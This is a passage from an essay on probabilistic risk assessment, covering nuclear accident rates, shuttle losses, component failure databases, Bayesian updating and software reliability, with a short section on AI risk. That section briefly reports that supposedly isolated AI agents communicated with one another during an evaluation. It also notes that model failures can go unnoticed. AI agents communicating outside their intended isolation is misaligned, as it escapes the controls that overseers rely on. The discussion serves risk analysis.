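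Fukushima is a harder case for the method. In March 2011 an earthquake cut off outside power to the Japanese plant and a tsunami flooded it. The wave disabled all but one of 13 backup diesel generators, and three cores melted (Raju 2014, *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*). American analysts had known for decades that a complete loss of power was among the most dangerous things that could happen to a plant, so the later part of the sequence was familiar. The weaknesses were the estimate of how often a wave of that size would arrive and the habit of analysing one reactor at a time.

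Siu and colleagues respond to the complaint that PRA failed to predict Fukushima by saying that PRA does not make predictions. Analysts who list an accident are calling it possible, and they aren't proved wrong if an unlikely one happens next. This is fair for any single accident. Over thousands of reactor-years, though, the total estimated accident frequency should bear some relation to the number of accidents that occur, or it is hard to see what the estimate means.

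Several people have made the comparison. Siu and colleagues collect estimates by Cochran, by Kaiser, and by Lelieveld, Kunkel and Lawrence, all from 2011 or 2012. With Raju's, they show how much depends on which reactors go into the count:

| Estimate | Accidents counted | Number | Rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cochran, 2011 | Any reactor ever connected to a grid, including experimental ones | 11 | 8 × 10⁻⁴ |
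| Raju | Commercial reactors with significant melting of fuel | 8 | 5.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Cochran, 2012 | Fermi 1, Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, three at Fukushima | 6 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Lelieveld and colleagues | Chernobyl, three at Fukushima | 4 | 3 × 10⁻⁴, adjusted to 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Kaiser | Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima as one | 3 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |

Raju's longer list includes two accidents at Saint-Laurent in France, one of which melted 50 kilograms of fuel, and one at Greifswald in East Germany. He leaves out Fermi 1, an American breeder reactor, because it was experimental, but Cochran includes it. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) gives three to five accidents in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years, depending on how one counts Fukushima. Raju counts it as three accidents because the total reactor-years include the operating years of all three reactors.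 That is right for estimating an average rate, but the same wave hit all three reactors, so they are not three independent pieces of evidence about how often reactors melt.

Siu and colleagues collected recent PRA results for 61 American reactors. The results range from 4 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year and average 5 × 10⁻⁵, the same as WASH-1400's average. The researchers call the match largely coincidental, because WASH-1400 gave no estimate for core melts caused by earthquakes or by fires inside the plant. Since 1975, owners have improved their plants, which lowers the estimates, and analysts have included more accident sequences, which raises them. The two changes have roughly cancelled out.

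If 5 × 10⁻⁵ had been the true rate everywhere, the world's 15,247 reactor-years up to the end of 2012 should have produced about 0.76 accidents. The chance of three or more would be about 1 in 24, of six or more about 1 in 7,000, and of eight or more about 1 in 700,000. The record is therefore hard to reconcile with the estimate if we use Kaiser's count, and Raju's count rules the estimate out, even allowing for the calculation wrongly treating the Fukushima reactors as independent.

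Siu and colleagues object to any such pooling, because plants differ and have changed over time. American light-water reactors alone have had one accident in about 3,840 reactor-years, from which they get a central estimate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, with a 90% interval from 10⁻⁵ to 8 × 10⁻⁴. The PRA average falls inside the interval, and at that average rate there was about a 17% chance of at least one accident. The American record is therefore consistent with the American estimates but too short to support them. Leaving out Fukushima is also too convenient, since its reactors were of an American design and any industry could keep its record clean by reclassifying each reactor after it melts down.

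Raju's main target is the still lower figures for new designs: 7.08 × 10⁻⁷ for the French EPR, 5.09 × 10⁻⁷ for Westinghouse's AP1000 and 10⁻⁷ for the Russian reactors at Kudankulam in India. He starts by treating all accident rates as equally likely and then updates on n accidents in T reactor-years. When λ₀T is small, the probability that the true rate is below λ₀ comes to approximately

P(λ < λ₀) ≈ (λ₀T)ⁿ⁺¹ ÷ (n + 1)!

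With λ₀ = 10⁻⁷, T = 15,247 and n = 6, this is about 4 × 10⁻²⁴. Raju concludes that PRA is seriously flawed. But the calculation shows only that past reactors did not have an accident rate of 10⁻⁷, and the makers of new reactors need not claim that they did. Raju anticipates this objection and allows for safety to improve with experience, by a factor of up to 50. Even with a 50-fold improvement, a fleet whose accident rate averaged 5.2 × 10⁻⁴ over its history would now have a rate of about 4 × 10⁻⁵, roughly 80 times the AP1000 figure. His assumptions therefore nearly ruled out the manufacturers' figures before he looked at the data. The rate of 4 × 10⁻⁵ is close to the PRA average for operating American plants, although the Fukushima accidents came late, which is evidence against such a steep improvement.

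The accident record therefore neither refutes nor supports the figures for the new designs. Those figures depend almost entirely on whether the list of accident sequences is complete. When the estimate is as low as 5 × 10⁻⁷, even a small chance of a serious omission adds more risk than all the listed sequences combined.

### The Space Shuttle

The American space shuttle is a better test, because it flew 135 times and NASA lost two of its crews. The first loss was Challenger, which broke up on the 25th flight, in January 1986. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in disaster. Managers gave figures as low as 1 in 100,000, which would mean losing about one shuttle in 270 years of daily launches. Working engineers said about 1 in 100. Over the whole program, about 1 flight in 68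 ended in disaster.

In 2011, as the shuttle programme was ending, NASA analysts used the PRA methods adopted after Challenger to reconstruct the risk of earlier flights. They put it at about 1 in 10 for the first flights and 1 in 90 for the last. If they were right, the managers had underestimated the early risk by a factor of ten thousand and the engineers by a factor of ten. At a risk of 1 in 10 per flight, the 24 safe flights before Challenger had a probability of about 8%. They were also poor evidence of safety, since the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 1 in 8 on the risk per flight after 24 safe flights.

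The engineers were much closer than the managers, but they were still too optimistic about a machine they knew well. The analysts of 2011 had the advantage of knowing what had gone wrong since then. In 2003 a piece of insulating foam from the fuel tank struck Columbia's wing during launch, and the shuttle broke up on its return. Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights, and managers had come to regard it as a maintenance problem. The Lewis panel had hoped that forerunners of this kind would reveal missing accident sequences, but the people who saw the earlier foam strikes did not recognise them as warnings of an accident.

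### Listing the failures of a general-purpose system

Reactor analysts get some help from physics, because every meltdown must involve too much heat, too little cooling, or both. They can divide these categories down to failures of individual pumps and valves. They may overlook a cause, such as a candle or a tsunami, but they will probably have listed its effect on the plant.

A general-purpose AI system has no single central hazard comparable to melting fuel in a reactor. The harm it might do depends partly on what its users want and what they have connected it to. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, argues that this puts AI outside the conditions in which PRA works well. It says analysts can specify and bound the ways a system fails in nuclear power and aerospace, but not for the most capable AI systems. For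 example, the independent evaluator METR reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated with one another during an evaluation that July, which an event tree based on the intended design would not have included.

Jackson and colleagues add that language models can fail in ways that hide the error. This weakens the argument from forerunners, which was the Lewis panel's best evidence that WASH-1400's list was nearly complete. Reactor owners filed 19,400 reports in eleven years because a pump that does not start is easy to notice, but an AI failure that nobody notices leaves no report to examine.

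The reply is that analysts do not need to foresee every scenario if they can cover every kind of hazard. Jackson and colleagues describe one such scheme, PRA for AI by Wisakanto and colleagues, which indexes hazards by categories such as a system's capabilities and the areas of life it can affect. Working through the categories should make it harder to forget a whole class of accidents. But a list of categories does not give the frequency of any accident. The heading "external flooding" would have covered the Fukushima tsunami, but engineers could not have used it to decide how high to build the seawall. Without frequencies, analysts also cannot apply the Lewis panel's test of whether the omitted sequences could double the risk.

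Analysts might do better with a narrower accident at the top of the fault tree, such as the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that someone would need to run a copy. The weights sit on particular machines, and a thief has to get them out through a network connection, on a storage device or with the help of someone who has access. If analysts knew every connection the machines really have, they could list those routes about as convincingly as engineers list the ways a reactor can lose its cooling. That list would cover only theft, and adding similar lists for a few other accidents would not give the frequency of AI catastrophes in general, because F(omitted) would still be unknown.

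## Where component failure rates come from

After listing the accident sequences, analysts need a failure rate or probability for every part of each sequence. They get these figures from records usually kept for other purposes, and much of their work is deciding what those records count.

### What a failure record needs

A usable record needs a component boundary, a failure mode, a count of failures and an exposure.

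The boundary determines which equipment belongs to the component. A diesel generator may or may not include its starter motors, fuel pumps and cooling system, and its failure rate depends on which of these are included. Boundaries also matter when analysts combine rates. The component data for WASH-1400 are in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Failure Data, Appendix III to Reactor Safety Study* (1975). Plants' reports did not separate pump failures from failures of the motors driving the pumps, so the appendix says not to add a separate rate for the motor, because that would count the same failures twice.

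The failure mode is the way the component fails. A valve can be dangerous because it sticks shut when water has to get through, or because it sticks open when water has to stay in. *Industry-Average Performance for Components and Initiating Events* (Ma, Wierman and Kvarfordt, 2021) lists 190 failures to open and 123 failures to close among motor-operated valves at American plants, over the same 593,626 demands. Someone also has to decide how bad a fault must be to count as a failure. Many of the instrument failures plants reported in 1972 were switches whose settings had drifted outside the permitted limits, which might or might not have mattered in an accident.

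Estimating a failure rate requires both the number of failures and the exposure, such as the number of times a pump was started. The exposure is often harder to find, because maintenance staff write a report when a pump breaks down but not each time it starts normally.

Different parts need different kinds of exposure, so analysts work with three figures:

- The operating failure rate is the number of failures per hour of running. It suits a pump that has started and has to keep going.
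- The standby failure rate is the number of failures per hour of waiting. It suits pipes, wires and other parts that do nothing until a test or an accident.
- The failure probability on demand is the share of occasions on which a part does not work when called on.

A demand probability and an hourly failure rate often describe the same standby part. If the part fails at a rate λ per hour and staff test it every T hours, a failure goes unnoticed for half the interval on average, so the chance that the part is broken at a random moment is about λT/2. With λ at 10⁻⁵ per hour, that chance is 0.0036 with monthly tests (T = 720) and about 0.04 with yearly tests. A demand probability measured at a plant that tests every month may therefore be far too low for a plant that tests once a year.

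Some parts fail because of the strain of starting, and testing them more often does not help. The T-Book, a handbook of failure rates for Nordic reactors, allows for both this and failure during standby. It gives a standby part a failure probability of q₀ + λt, where q₀ is the chance that starting breaks it, λ is its failure rate on standby, and t is the time since the last test. Analysts estimate q₀ and λ together by comparing parts tested at different intervals. *Component Reliability in the T-Book* (Olsson, Persson Sunde and Gudmundsson, 2014) reports doubts that this is practical, since failures are often too few to estimate even one number well.

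### The data behind WASH-1400

Rasmussen's team collected failure rates from the Navy, the Air Force, NASA, general industry and nuclear plants. The nuclear records were the most relevant but were awkward to use, because plants had kept them "with little view toward quantitative evaluations", according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Older records contained less information that could be counted.

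The team therefore took its nuclear averages from a single year, 1972, when utilities reported about 700 failures and anomalies to the AEC. It kept only the 303 safety-relevant failures from the 17 plants that had operated all year (eight pressurized water reactors and nine boiling water reactors). Valves accounted for 34% of these failures, instruments for 16%, pumps and control rods for 8% each, and diesel generators for 7%.

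To turn a count into a standby failure rate, the team used

λ = n ÷ (P × C × T)

where n is the number of failures, P the number of plants (17), C the average number of such components in a plant's safety systems, and T the hours in a year (8,760). For a probability on demand, the average number of tests per component replaces T. The failures came from reports, but C was the team's estimate for a typical plant. Half of the calculation was therefore a count and the other half was informed guesswork.

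Diesel generators show how much the estimated failure probability depends on the assumed number of demands. They accounted for about 21 of the 303 failures. If each of the 17 plants had two diesels and tested them monthly (illustrative assumptions, not the team's), there would be 17 × 2 × 12 = 408 demands in a year and a failure probability of about 0.05. If the plants averaged three diesels, the same 21 failures would give about 0.03. Not all 21 were failures to start. Rust particles in an air relay stopped one diesel from starting, but another lost a coolant hose, and a third started and then could not take on more load.

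The team rounded every figure to the nearest half power of ten, so that each begins with a 1 or a 3, and did not claim to resolve differences of this size. For example, 0.05 and 0.03 both become 3 × 10⁻². The team argued that the final risk estimate only had to be right to about an order of magnitude, so the inputs could be equally rough. This let it use sources that an engineer designing a particular pump would have rejected. It also sorted most components only by general type, ignoring manufacturer and model.

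For each component, the team plotted the values from its various sources and laid a range over them that covered about 90% of the points. People with experience in reliability work or plant operation decided how much weight each point deserved. The sources generally agreed to within one or two orders of magnitude, so most of the ranges are that wide. The two ends of a range fix a log-normal curve:

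median = √(lower × upper)

error factor = √(upper ÷ lower)

The range for a diesel failing to start is 0.01 to 0.1 per demand, which gives a median of about 0.03, an error factor of about 3, and a mean of 0.04.

Applied to the 1972 counts, standard statistical formulas gave narrower ranges, with 90% intervals that were typically a factor of three to ten wide. The team sensibly set these aside because they allow only for chance in the number of failures, and not for the errors that come from lumping together different makes of equipment and different ways of failing. The team also found that the nuclear data were consistent with its own ranges, but this agreement is partly circular because it had used nuclear experience, where available, as the main basis for setting them.

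WASH-1400's ranges could differ from those in its industrial sources. For a diesel that fails while running under emergency load, the sources gave between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³ failures per hour. WASH-1400 used 3 × 10⁻⁴ to 3 × 10⁻², so its upper limit was thirty times the highest industrial figure.

### Thin data and accident conditions

Lewis and colleagues questioned both whether there were enough data and whether the data were relevant. They found many inputs "very skimpy", and in some cases the team had derived a whole distribution from a few points. In its analysis of the Browns Ferry fire, for example, the team needed the chance that a valve would still work at a given time after the fire began. It knew roughly when several valves had failed, so it assumed an exponential curve and used that one time to set the curve's only parameter. The reviewers accepted that analysts sometimes have nothing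 better, but the uncertainty is then large, and analysts have to carry it through to the final answer.

Relevance is harder to judge because it takes engineering judgment, and no statistical test can settle it. Most of the failure rates came from equipment working in ordinary conditions, but a pump inside the containment during an accident may have to work in steam, heat and radiation. Rasmussen's team therefore gave such pumps a separate range, from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻² failures per hour, based on a limited series of tests under simulated accident conditions and experience with pumps in very hot test reactors. The team made no adjustment for valves, reasoning that they would finish their work within minutes, before the conditions could damage them.

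Lewis and colleagues still thought the team had been right to use non-nuclear data, calling it "the best that could be done". They wanted the NRC to look for better data where the existing data were thinnest, and to use a formal procedure to continuously update the estimates with new failures. Both largely happened over the following decades.

### Pooling the records

Since Three Mile Island, American utilities have collected much of their data through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they founded in 1979. St. Germain (2014), in *NRC Reactor Operating Experience Data*, writes that every American nuclear plant reports equipment failures to INPO. Its database then covered more than a million devices, about 140,000 of which it classed as key components. INPO passes the data to Idaho National Laboratory under a contract with the NRC. Plants do not write their reports for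 risk analysis, so engineers at the laboratory reclassify the relevant failures, and a second engineer checks each record. Plants must also report certain events directly to the NRC, and these reports supply the data on initiating events.

The laboratory turns these records into average rates for the whole industry. *Industry-Average Performance for Components and Initiating Events* (Eide, Wierman and colleagues, 2007), usually cited as NUREG/CR-6928, was the first edition and used data up to 2002. The latest update, by Ma and colleagues, mostly uses data from 2006 to 2020. Earlier updates kept 1998 as the starting year and added new data. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Industry Average Parameter Estimates*, the laboratory switched to the most recent 15 years in response to comments from the industry, whose performance had continued to improve. Older data add to the count of failures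 but may describe equipment and maintenance practices that no longer exist.

Swedish power companies began pooling their failure reports voluntarily in the mid-1970s, and a Finnish company joined in 1981. Maintenance engineers at each plant report each failure and its repair. Risø National Laboratory's *Analysis tools for reliability databases* puts the membership at 12 Swedish plants and two Finnish ones. The first edition of the resulting handbook, the T-Book, drew on only 21 reactor-years of operation in 1982, but the seventh, in 2010, drew on 378. Olsson and colleagues write that the database covers about 600,000 components, of which about 23,000 are represented in the T-Book. The handbook counts only critical failures, meaning those that stop a component from working or lead to a repair. A similar German database covers 19 German plants, one Dutch and one Swiss.

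Oil companies operating in the North Sea started their own pool, OREDA (Offshore and Onshore Reliability Data), in the early 1980s. Members contribute maintenance records from their platforms and subsea equipment, and the project has collected tens of thousands of failure records. Members can use the database, and other engineers can buy a handbook of averages. The *PDS Data Handbook* (2021), a separate industry handbook, covers safety, subsea and drilling equipment. Its latest edition has enough data to give separate rates for some sensors and valves by size, how they measure or what fluid they handle.

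Competing nuclear utilities share records of their own breakdowns partly because each has too few to learn much from alone. By the figures in Ma and colleagues, an American emergency diesel fails to start about once in 26 years, so a plant with two of them would see one such failure about every 13 years. No plant could estimate the rate from its own experience before the diesels were due for replacement. The terms of sharing also help, because INPO's data are proprietary and the laboratory may publish averages but not reports that identify a plant. A utility gains little commercially from keeping its failure records secret, and it has a further motive to share them because an accident at one plant can bring new rules and public opposition for all nuclear utilities.

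### The same diesel, 45 years later

Ma and colleagues give rates for emergency diesels that can be set beside the ranges from 1975:

| | WASH-1400 range | Failures and exposure, 2006–2020 | Mean in 2020 update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails to start | 0.01 to 0.1 per demand | 136 in 61,363 demands | 0.0022 per demand |
| Fails in the first hour | No separate figure | 172 in 53,343 hours | 0.0033 per hour |
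| Fails after the first hour | 3 × 10⁻⁴ to 3 × 10⁻² per hour (all running) | 155 in 137,584 hours | 0.0012 per hour |

The new figure for failure to start is less than a quarter of the bottom of the old range and about a fourteenth of the old median. Part of this difference comes from definitions. In WASH-1400, a failure on demand could include a diesel that started but stopped too soon to be useful, and the modern tables count many of those as failures in the first hour. Adding the modern figures for starting and for the first hour gives about 0.0055, which is still below the old range. The rate of failure while running has changed less and is well inside the 1975 range. Diesels probably did become more reliable, as the laboratory says of the industry's equipment in general, but the 1972 data were too crude to show by how much.

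The modern figure is also far more precise, with a 90% interval from 0.0015 to 0.0030. If each of the two diesels in the earlier example had a 0.0022 chance of failing instead of 0.03, the calculated chance of both failing would be about 190 times lower. As data on single components improve, the answer depends more on whether the failures are independent.

### Combining an industry rate with one plant's record

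A plant's owner wants the failure rate of its own diesels rather than an industry average. But the IAEA (1988), the United Nations' nuclear agency, considered it unrealistic to expect one plant's operating history to provide meaningful rates for every failure in its PRA. It found that most studies took some rates from general sources and got others by Bayesian updating, in which the analyst starts with the industry's rate and adjusts it using the plant's own record.

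The method starts with a curve showing how plausible each possible rate λ is before the analyst looks at the plant. For failures per hour, the usual choice is a gamma distribution, which is proportional to

λ^(α−1) × e^(−βλ)

and has a mean of α/β. If failures occur at random at a steady rate, the chance of n failures in t hours follows a Poisson distribution, which is proportional to λⁿ × e^(−λt). Multiplying the two gives

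λ^(α+n−1) × e^(−(β+t)λ)

The updated distribution is also a gamma distribution, with the plant's n failures added to α and its t hours added to β. The industry's experience therefore acts like an earlier record of α failures in β hours.

For a diesel that fails after its first hour of running, Ma and colleagues give α = 3.83 and β = 3,250 hours, a mean of 0.00118 failures per hour. Although the data cover 137,584 hours, β is only 3,250 because failure rates differ from plant to plant, which makes the average a less precise estimate for any one diesel than the total hours suggest.

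Suppose that a plant's two diesels have together run for 400 hours beyond the first hour of each start. The table shows the result for three hypothetical records:

| Failures in 400 hours | Rate from the plant's record alone | Updated rate | Chance of at least this many failures, given the industry curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.00105 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.005 | 0.0016 | 9% |
| 6 | 0.015 | 0.0027 | About 1 in 11,000 |

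With no failures, the plant's own record gives its diesels a failure rate of zero, which is not credible. The updated estimate is instead a little below the industry average. With two failures, the plant's record alone gives a rate four times the average, but the updated estimate is only about a third above average, because the plant's 400 hours are 11% of the combined 3,650.

The last row shows how combining a plant's data with the industry's can hide the plant's bad record. Six failures would be extraordinary for any diesel in the population that the industry curve describes, so something is probably wrong with these two. The formula nevertheless gives a rate less than a fifth of the one observed. O'Reilly's *Appendix B Generic Failure Data*, which reprints the American figures, repeats a caution from Ma and colleagues that analysts should check whether the two sets of data are consistent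 before combining them.

The plant's own experience also takes a long time to change the estimate much. American diesels ran an average of about 39 hours a year, not counting the first hour after each start, so two of them would need more than 40 years to accumulate 3,250 hours.

### Rates with little behind them

Even the largest databases include components with no recorded failures. Ma and colleagues found no failures to open in 44,791 demands on check valves, which let water flow only one way. They count zero failures as half a failure, a standard statistical convention, which gives a mean failure probability of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per demand. The 90% interval runs from 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 4 × 10⁻⁵, a factor of about a thousand. The upper end is useful evidence that the valves are reliable, but the lower end depends almost entirely on the convention.

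For the valves and pumps in the same tables, the rate of large external leaks is always 7% of the rate of small ones, because it is calculated from a fixed ratio carried over from the 2007 edition. Only the small leaks are counted for each type of component. Both rates are printed to three significant digits, so a reader could easily mistake the calculated rate for one based on counts.

Most demands in the databases are tests, and a component may behave differently in a real demand. For relief and safety valves, Ma and colleagues now use only real demands, which they consider more representative, but this leaves much less data. Between 1988 and 2020, the safety valves on the cooling systems of pressurized water reactors had only four recorded real demands, and failed to close again in two of them. The published estimate of that failure probability, from a Bayesian update, is 4%. The updated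 distribution has the weight of about 60 demands, only four of which were observed, so it mostly reflects the analysts' starting assumptions. Four demands are too few to show that the true probability is near 50%, but with two failures among them, they give little reason for confidence in the 4% estimate.

Handbooks are less reliable for technology that changes quickly. MIL-HDBK-217, the American military's handbook for electronics, gives each type of part a basic failure rate and multiplies it by factors for temperature, quality and surroundings. An engineer adds up the results to predict how often a radio or a computer will fail. The Defense Department last revised the handbook in 1995, so it has no data on parts introduced since then. Critics also object that adding up the rates for individual parts leaves out design mistakes, manufacturing faults and software errors, which often cause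 electronic equipment to fail. The handbook can still help engineers compare two similar designs, but its prediction for a new product may be too high or too low by a large factor.

Nuclear plants face a version of this problem as they replace older controls with digital ones. A study for the NRC searched INPO's records and the plants' reports for failures of digital equipment, and suggested adding such failures to the agency's regular data collection. That would supply a count, but a software error is present in every copy from installation, so running the same program for longer under the same conditions may reveal very little about it. The diesel figures are good because hundreds of similar machines did the same job for 15 years.

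## When the failures of one unit tell you about another

An engineer who uses the record of old diesels to predict how often a new one will fail assumes that the machines are exchangeable, meaning alike in some relevant way but not necessarily identical. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti worked out this condition around 1930. The assumption is fairly safe for diesels of similar make and use. It is harder to defend for software, and harder still for AI models, because developers keep replacing them.

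### Exchangeable units

Units are exchangeable if swapping them would not change one's beliefs about their failures. Let xᵢ be 1 if unit i fails on its next demand and 0 if it works. The formal condition, as stated by Bernardo (1996), in *The Concept of Exchangeability and its Applications*, is

p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = p(x_π(1), x_π(2), …, x_π(n))

for every permutation π, meaning every way of reordering the labels. An engineer who accepts this for a group of pumps thinks it exactly as likely that pump 3 fails and pump 7 works as the other way round.

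Pumps can be exchangeable even if they differ. One may have a badly cast impeller, but the pumps are exchangeable as long as the engineer has no reason to suspect one more than another. If she learns that pump 4 came from a faulty batch, it is no longer exchangeable with the rest, even though the pumps have not changed.

Units can be exchangeable without being independent. Suppose a new type of valve is either good, failing once in a hundred demands, or poor, failing once in ten, and the engineer gives each possibility a 50% chance. Her failure probability for any one valve is then 0.055. If the first valve she tests fails, the design is probably poor, and her estimate for the second valve rises to 0.092. If she thought the valves were independent, failures of the first would not change her estimate for the second, and she could not use data from one valve to estimate another.

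De Finetti's theorem connects the two ideas. If a sequence of units is exchangeable and could in principle go on forever, then

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ p(x₁ | θ) × … × p(xₙ | θ) × p(θ) dθ

where θ is the share of units that would fail in the long run and p(θ) describes what the engineer believes about θ beforehand. Once θ is known, the failures are independent, so everything she learns from one unit about another she learns by way of θ. Bernardo stresses that this is an existence theorem. It shows that a prior p(θ) must exist but never what it is.

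### Pumps that are similar but unequal

Bernardo's example is a drug trial whose subjects differ in dose, sex and ethnic group. He would be reluctant to treat all the subjects as exchangeable, but would often do so for those who match on all three. The same problem arises with pumps at different plants, since one plant may have dirtier water or better mechanics than another.

A hierarchical model deals with this at two levels. Each pump has its own failure rate, and the analyst treats the rates themselves as exchangeable, as if somebody had drawn them at random from a population curve. The shape of the curve is also unknown, and every pump's record helps to estimate it:

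- failures of pump i in tᵢ hours follow a Poisson distribution with mean λᵢtᵢ
- each λᵢ comes from a gamma distribution with parameters α and β
- α and β have a prior distribution of their own

The industry curve for diesels, with α = 3.83 and β = 3,250 hours, is a population curve of this kind. The model estimates each pump's failure rate as a weighted average of the pump's own rate and the population's, with a weight of t ÷ (β + t) on the pump's own record. Bernardo derives a similar weight for normally distributed measurements, nσ₀² ÷ (nσ₀² + σ²), where n is the number of measurements on the unit, σ is their scatter, and σ₀ is the spread between units. The more the units differ, the more weight each unit's own record gets.

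The table shows this for a pump that has failed four times in 1,000 hours. In all three hypothetical populations, the average is one failure per 1,000 hours.

| Standard deviation between pumps, as a share of the mean | α and β | Weight on the pump's own record | Updated failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 and 100,000 | 1% | 0.00103 |
| 100% | 1 and 1,000 | 50% | 0.0025 |
| 316% | 0.1 and 100 | 91% | 0.0037 |

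A new pump has no record, so its estimate is the population curve. More hours on the old pumps will locate that curve more exactly, but they can't make it narrower than the real differences between pumps. The analyst needs many pumps to measure those differences, because even a million hours on three pumps would leave their size almost unknown.

### Choosing the population

Analysts still have to decide which pumps' failure data to group together. The data appendix to WASH-1400 lists the characteristics that make up a component's "pedigree": its general type, manufacturer, failure mode, specifications and environment. Using only components that match on every characteristic gives the most relevant data, but usually very little.

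Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. Any event belongs to many classes, and its probability can change with the one we choose. The published rates of reactor accidents differed by a factor of four partly because analysts counted different sets of reactors. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that versions of the problem arise for the main views of probability, including the view that probabilities are degrees of belief, though people often treat it as a defect of the view that they are frequencies. So an engineer can't avoid the problem by calling her figure a personal judgement, since she still has to judge which resemblances matter.

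*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* points out that no finite amount of data and computation can find or verify a class so uniform that dividing it further would not change the probability. Hierarchical models make the choice of class less drastic, since the estimate for a pump can draw on data from other equipment, with more weight given to more similar equipment. For machines like diesels, decades of records show roughly how much related machines differ.

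### One program in many copies

Copies of a program lack the variation between units that makes data from a thousand pumps informative. Butler and Finelli note in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper, that programs do not wear out and that their faults are present from the start. A conventional program's failures look random only because its inputs arrive unpredictably. Because every copy has the same faults, copies can fail together. Running a thousand copies can therefore test inputs a thousand times as fast, but it tests only one design.

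For the most critical software, even that is too slow. The requirement most often quoted for civil aircraft was fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Even at that rate, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) estimate in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Butler and Finelli consider a slightly different target, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight. Testers would have to run such a system for an average of 10¹⁰ hours, more than a million years, to see it fail once. With 10,000 copies running at the same time, they would need 114 years.

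Fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement does not help much. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalysed, one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years. The bugs that cause failures most often tend to appear first, so each later one takes longer to find and fixing it helps less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. They add that a repair can introduce a new fault, with no limit on how much worse that fault could be.

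They also ask what a spotless test record is worth to someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of a further t hours without one is

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

A thousand hours of testing without failure therefore justify even odds that the next thousand will also be free of failure, or 90% confidence in the next 111. Even odds for a billion hours require either a billion hours of testing without failure or strong grounds for confidence before testing starts.

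A developer's earlier products might provide such grounds. If its methods have produced n programs that all met the requirement, the expected probability that the next will too is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After ten successes, this is 11/12. Even this modest figure assumes that the programs are comparable trials. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two programs are. They asked whether building an automatic landing system is enough like building a plane's flight controls for experience with one to count towards the other.

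Eighteen years later, Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They stood by their main argument but denied having set any fixed numerical limit. Faster computers had by then made very long simulated tests practical, so the doubt was now about the test equipment and the "oracle", the procedure that decides whether each output was correct.

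Less demanding claims are easy to test. By the 3/n bound, about 3,000 tests without a failure support a failure probability below 1 in 1,000. At one test a second, these tests take 50 minutes.

However, the result holds only for that version of the program and that mix of inputs. Suppose one unusual kind of input makes up 0.1% of the tests but 5% of real use, and the program fails on half of those inputs. It would fail one test in 2,000 on average and have a 22% chance of passing all 3,000. In use it would fail on one input in 40, which is 25 times the supposed limit.

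### Conservative Bayesian inference

Testers often have other evidence, such as a careful design review, and would like to use it to run fewer tests. Bayesian updating allows this, but it normally starts from a complete prior distribution. Few people could defend their choice of distribution, and when the tests produce no failures, the result depends heavily on it.

Conservative Bayesian inference uses only the beliefs an assessor can justify. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) starts with a single claim by an expert. *Assessing safety-critical systems from operational testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses a confidence θ that the failure probability is no higher than some engineering goal ε, and a floor below which nobody believes it could lie. Infinitely many prior distributions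 fit these beliefs. The method finds the one that leaves the assessor least confident after the tests, so an arbitrary choice of prior can't add confidence.

For n tests without a failure, the worst curve has only two points. It puts probability θ on a failure rate of exactly ε, and the rest just above the limit p that the assessor hopes to establish. The confidence that the true rate is no higher than p is then at least

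θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

If the limit on a program's failure rate is 1 in 1,000 and the goal is 1 in 100,000, an assessor who is already 90% sure that the program meets the goal needs about 750 clean tests to be 95% sure that it meets the limit. One who is 50% sure needs about 3,000, the same as in the classical calculation, and one who is 10% sure needs about 5,200. Prior evidence that justifies 90% confidence can therefore replace about three-quarters of the classical testing. No number of clean tests can support a limit lower than the goal, because the assessor stated no belief about rates below it.

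### Driverless cars after an update

Driverless cars are a useful middle case. They depend on machine learning and their developers update them often, but they do one kind of job, and the developers can count miles and crashes.

Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. Showing with 95% confidence that a driverless car does no worse takes 275 million miles without a fatality under the classical method. Using conservative Bayesian inference, Zhao and colleagues get 69 million miles if the assessor starts out 90% sure that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, and 476 million if the assessor starts out only 10% sure.

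Now suppose that the car has driven its 69 million miles and the developer changes the software. According to Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, standard methods treat any change in a system or its use as invalidating the earlier evidence. Zhao and colleagues class a thoroughly retrained component as a change of this kind, but they try to save some of the old record by asking how confident the assessor is that the new version is no worse:

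| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a fatality |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

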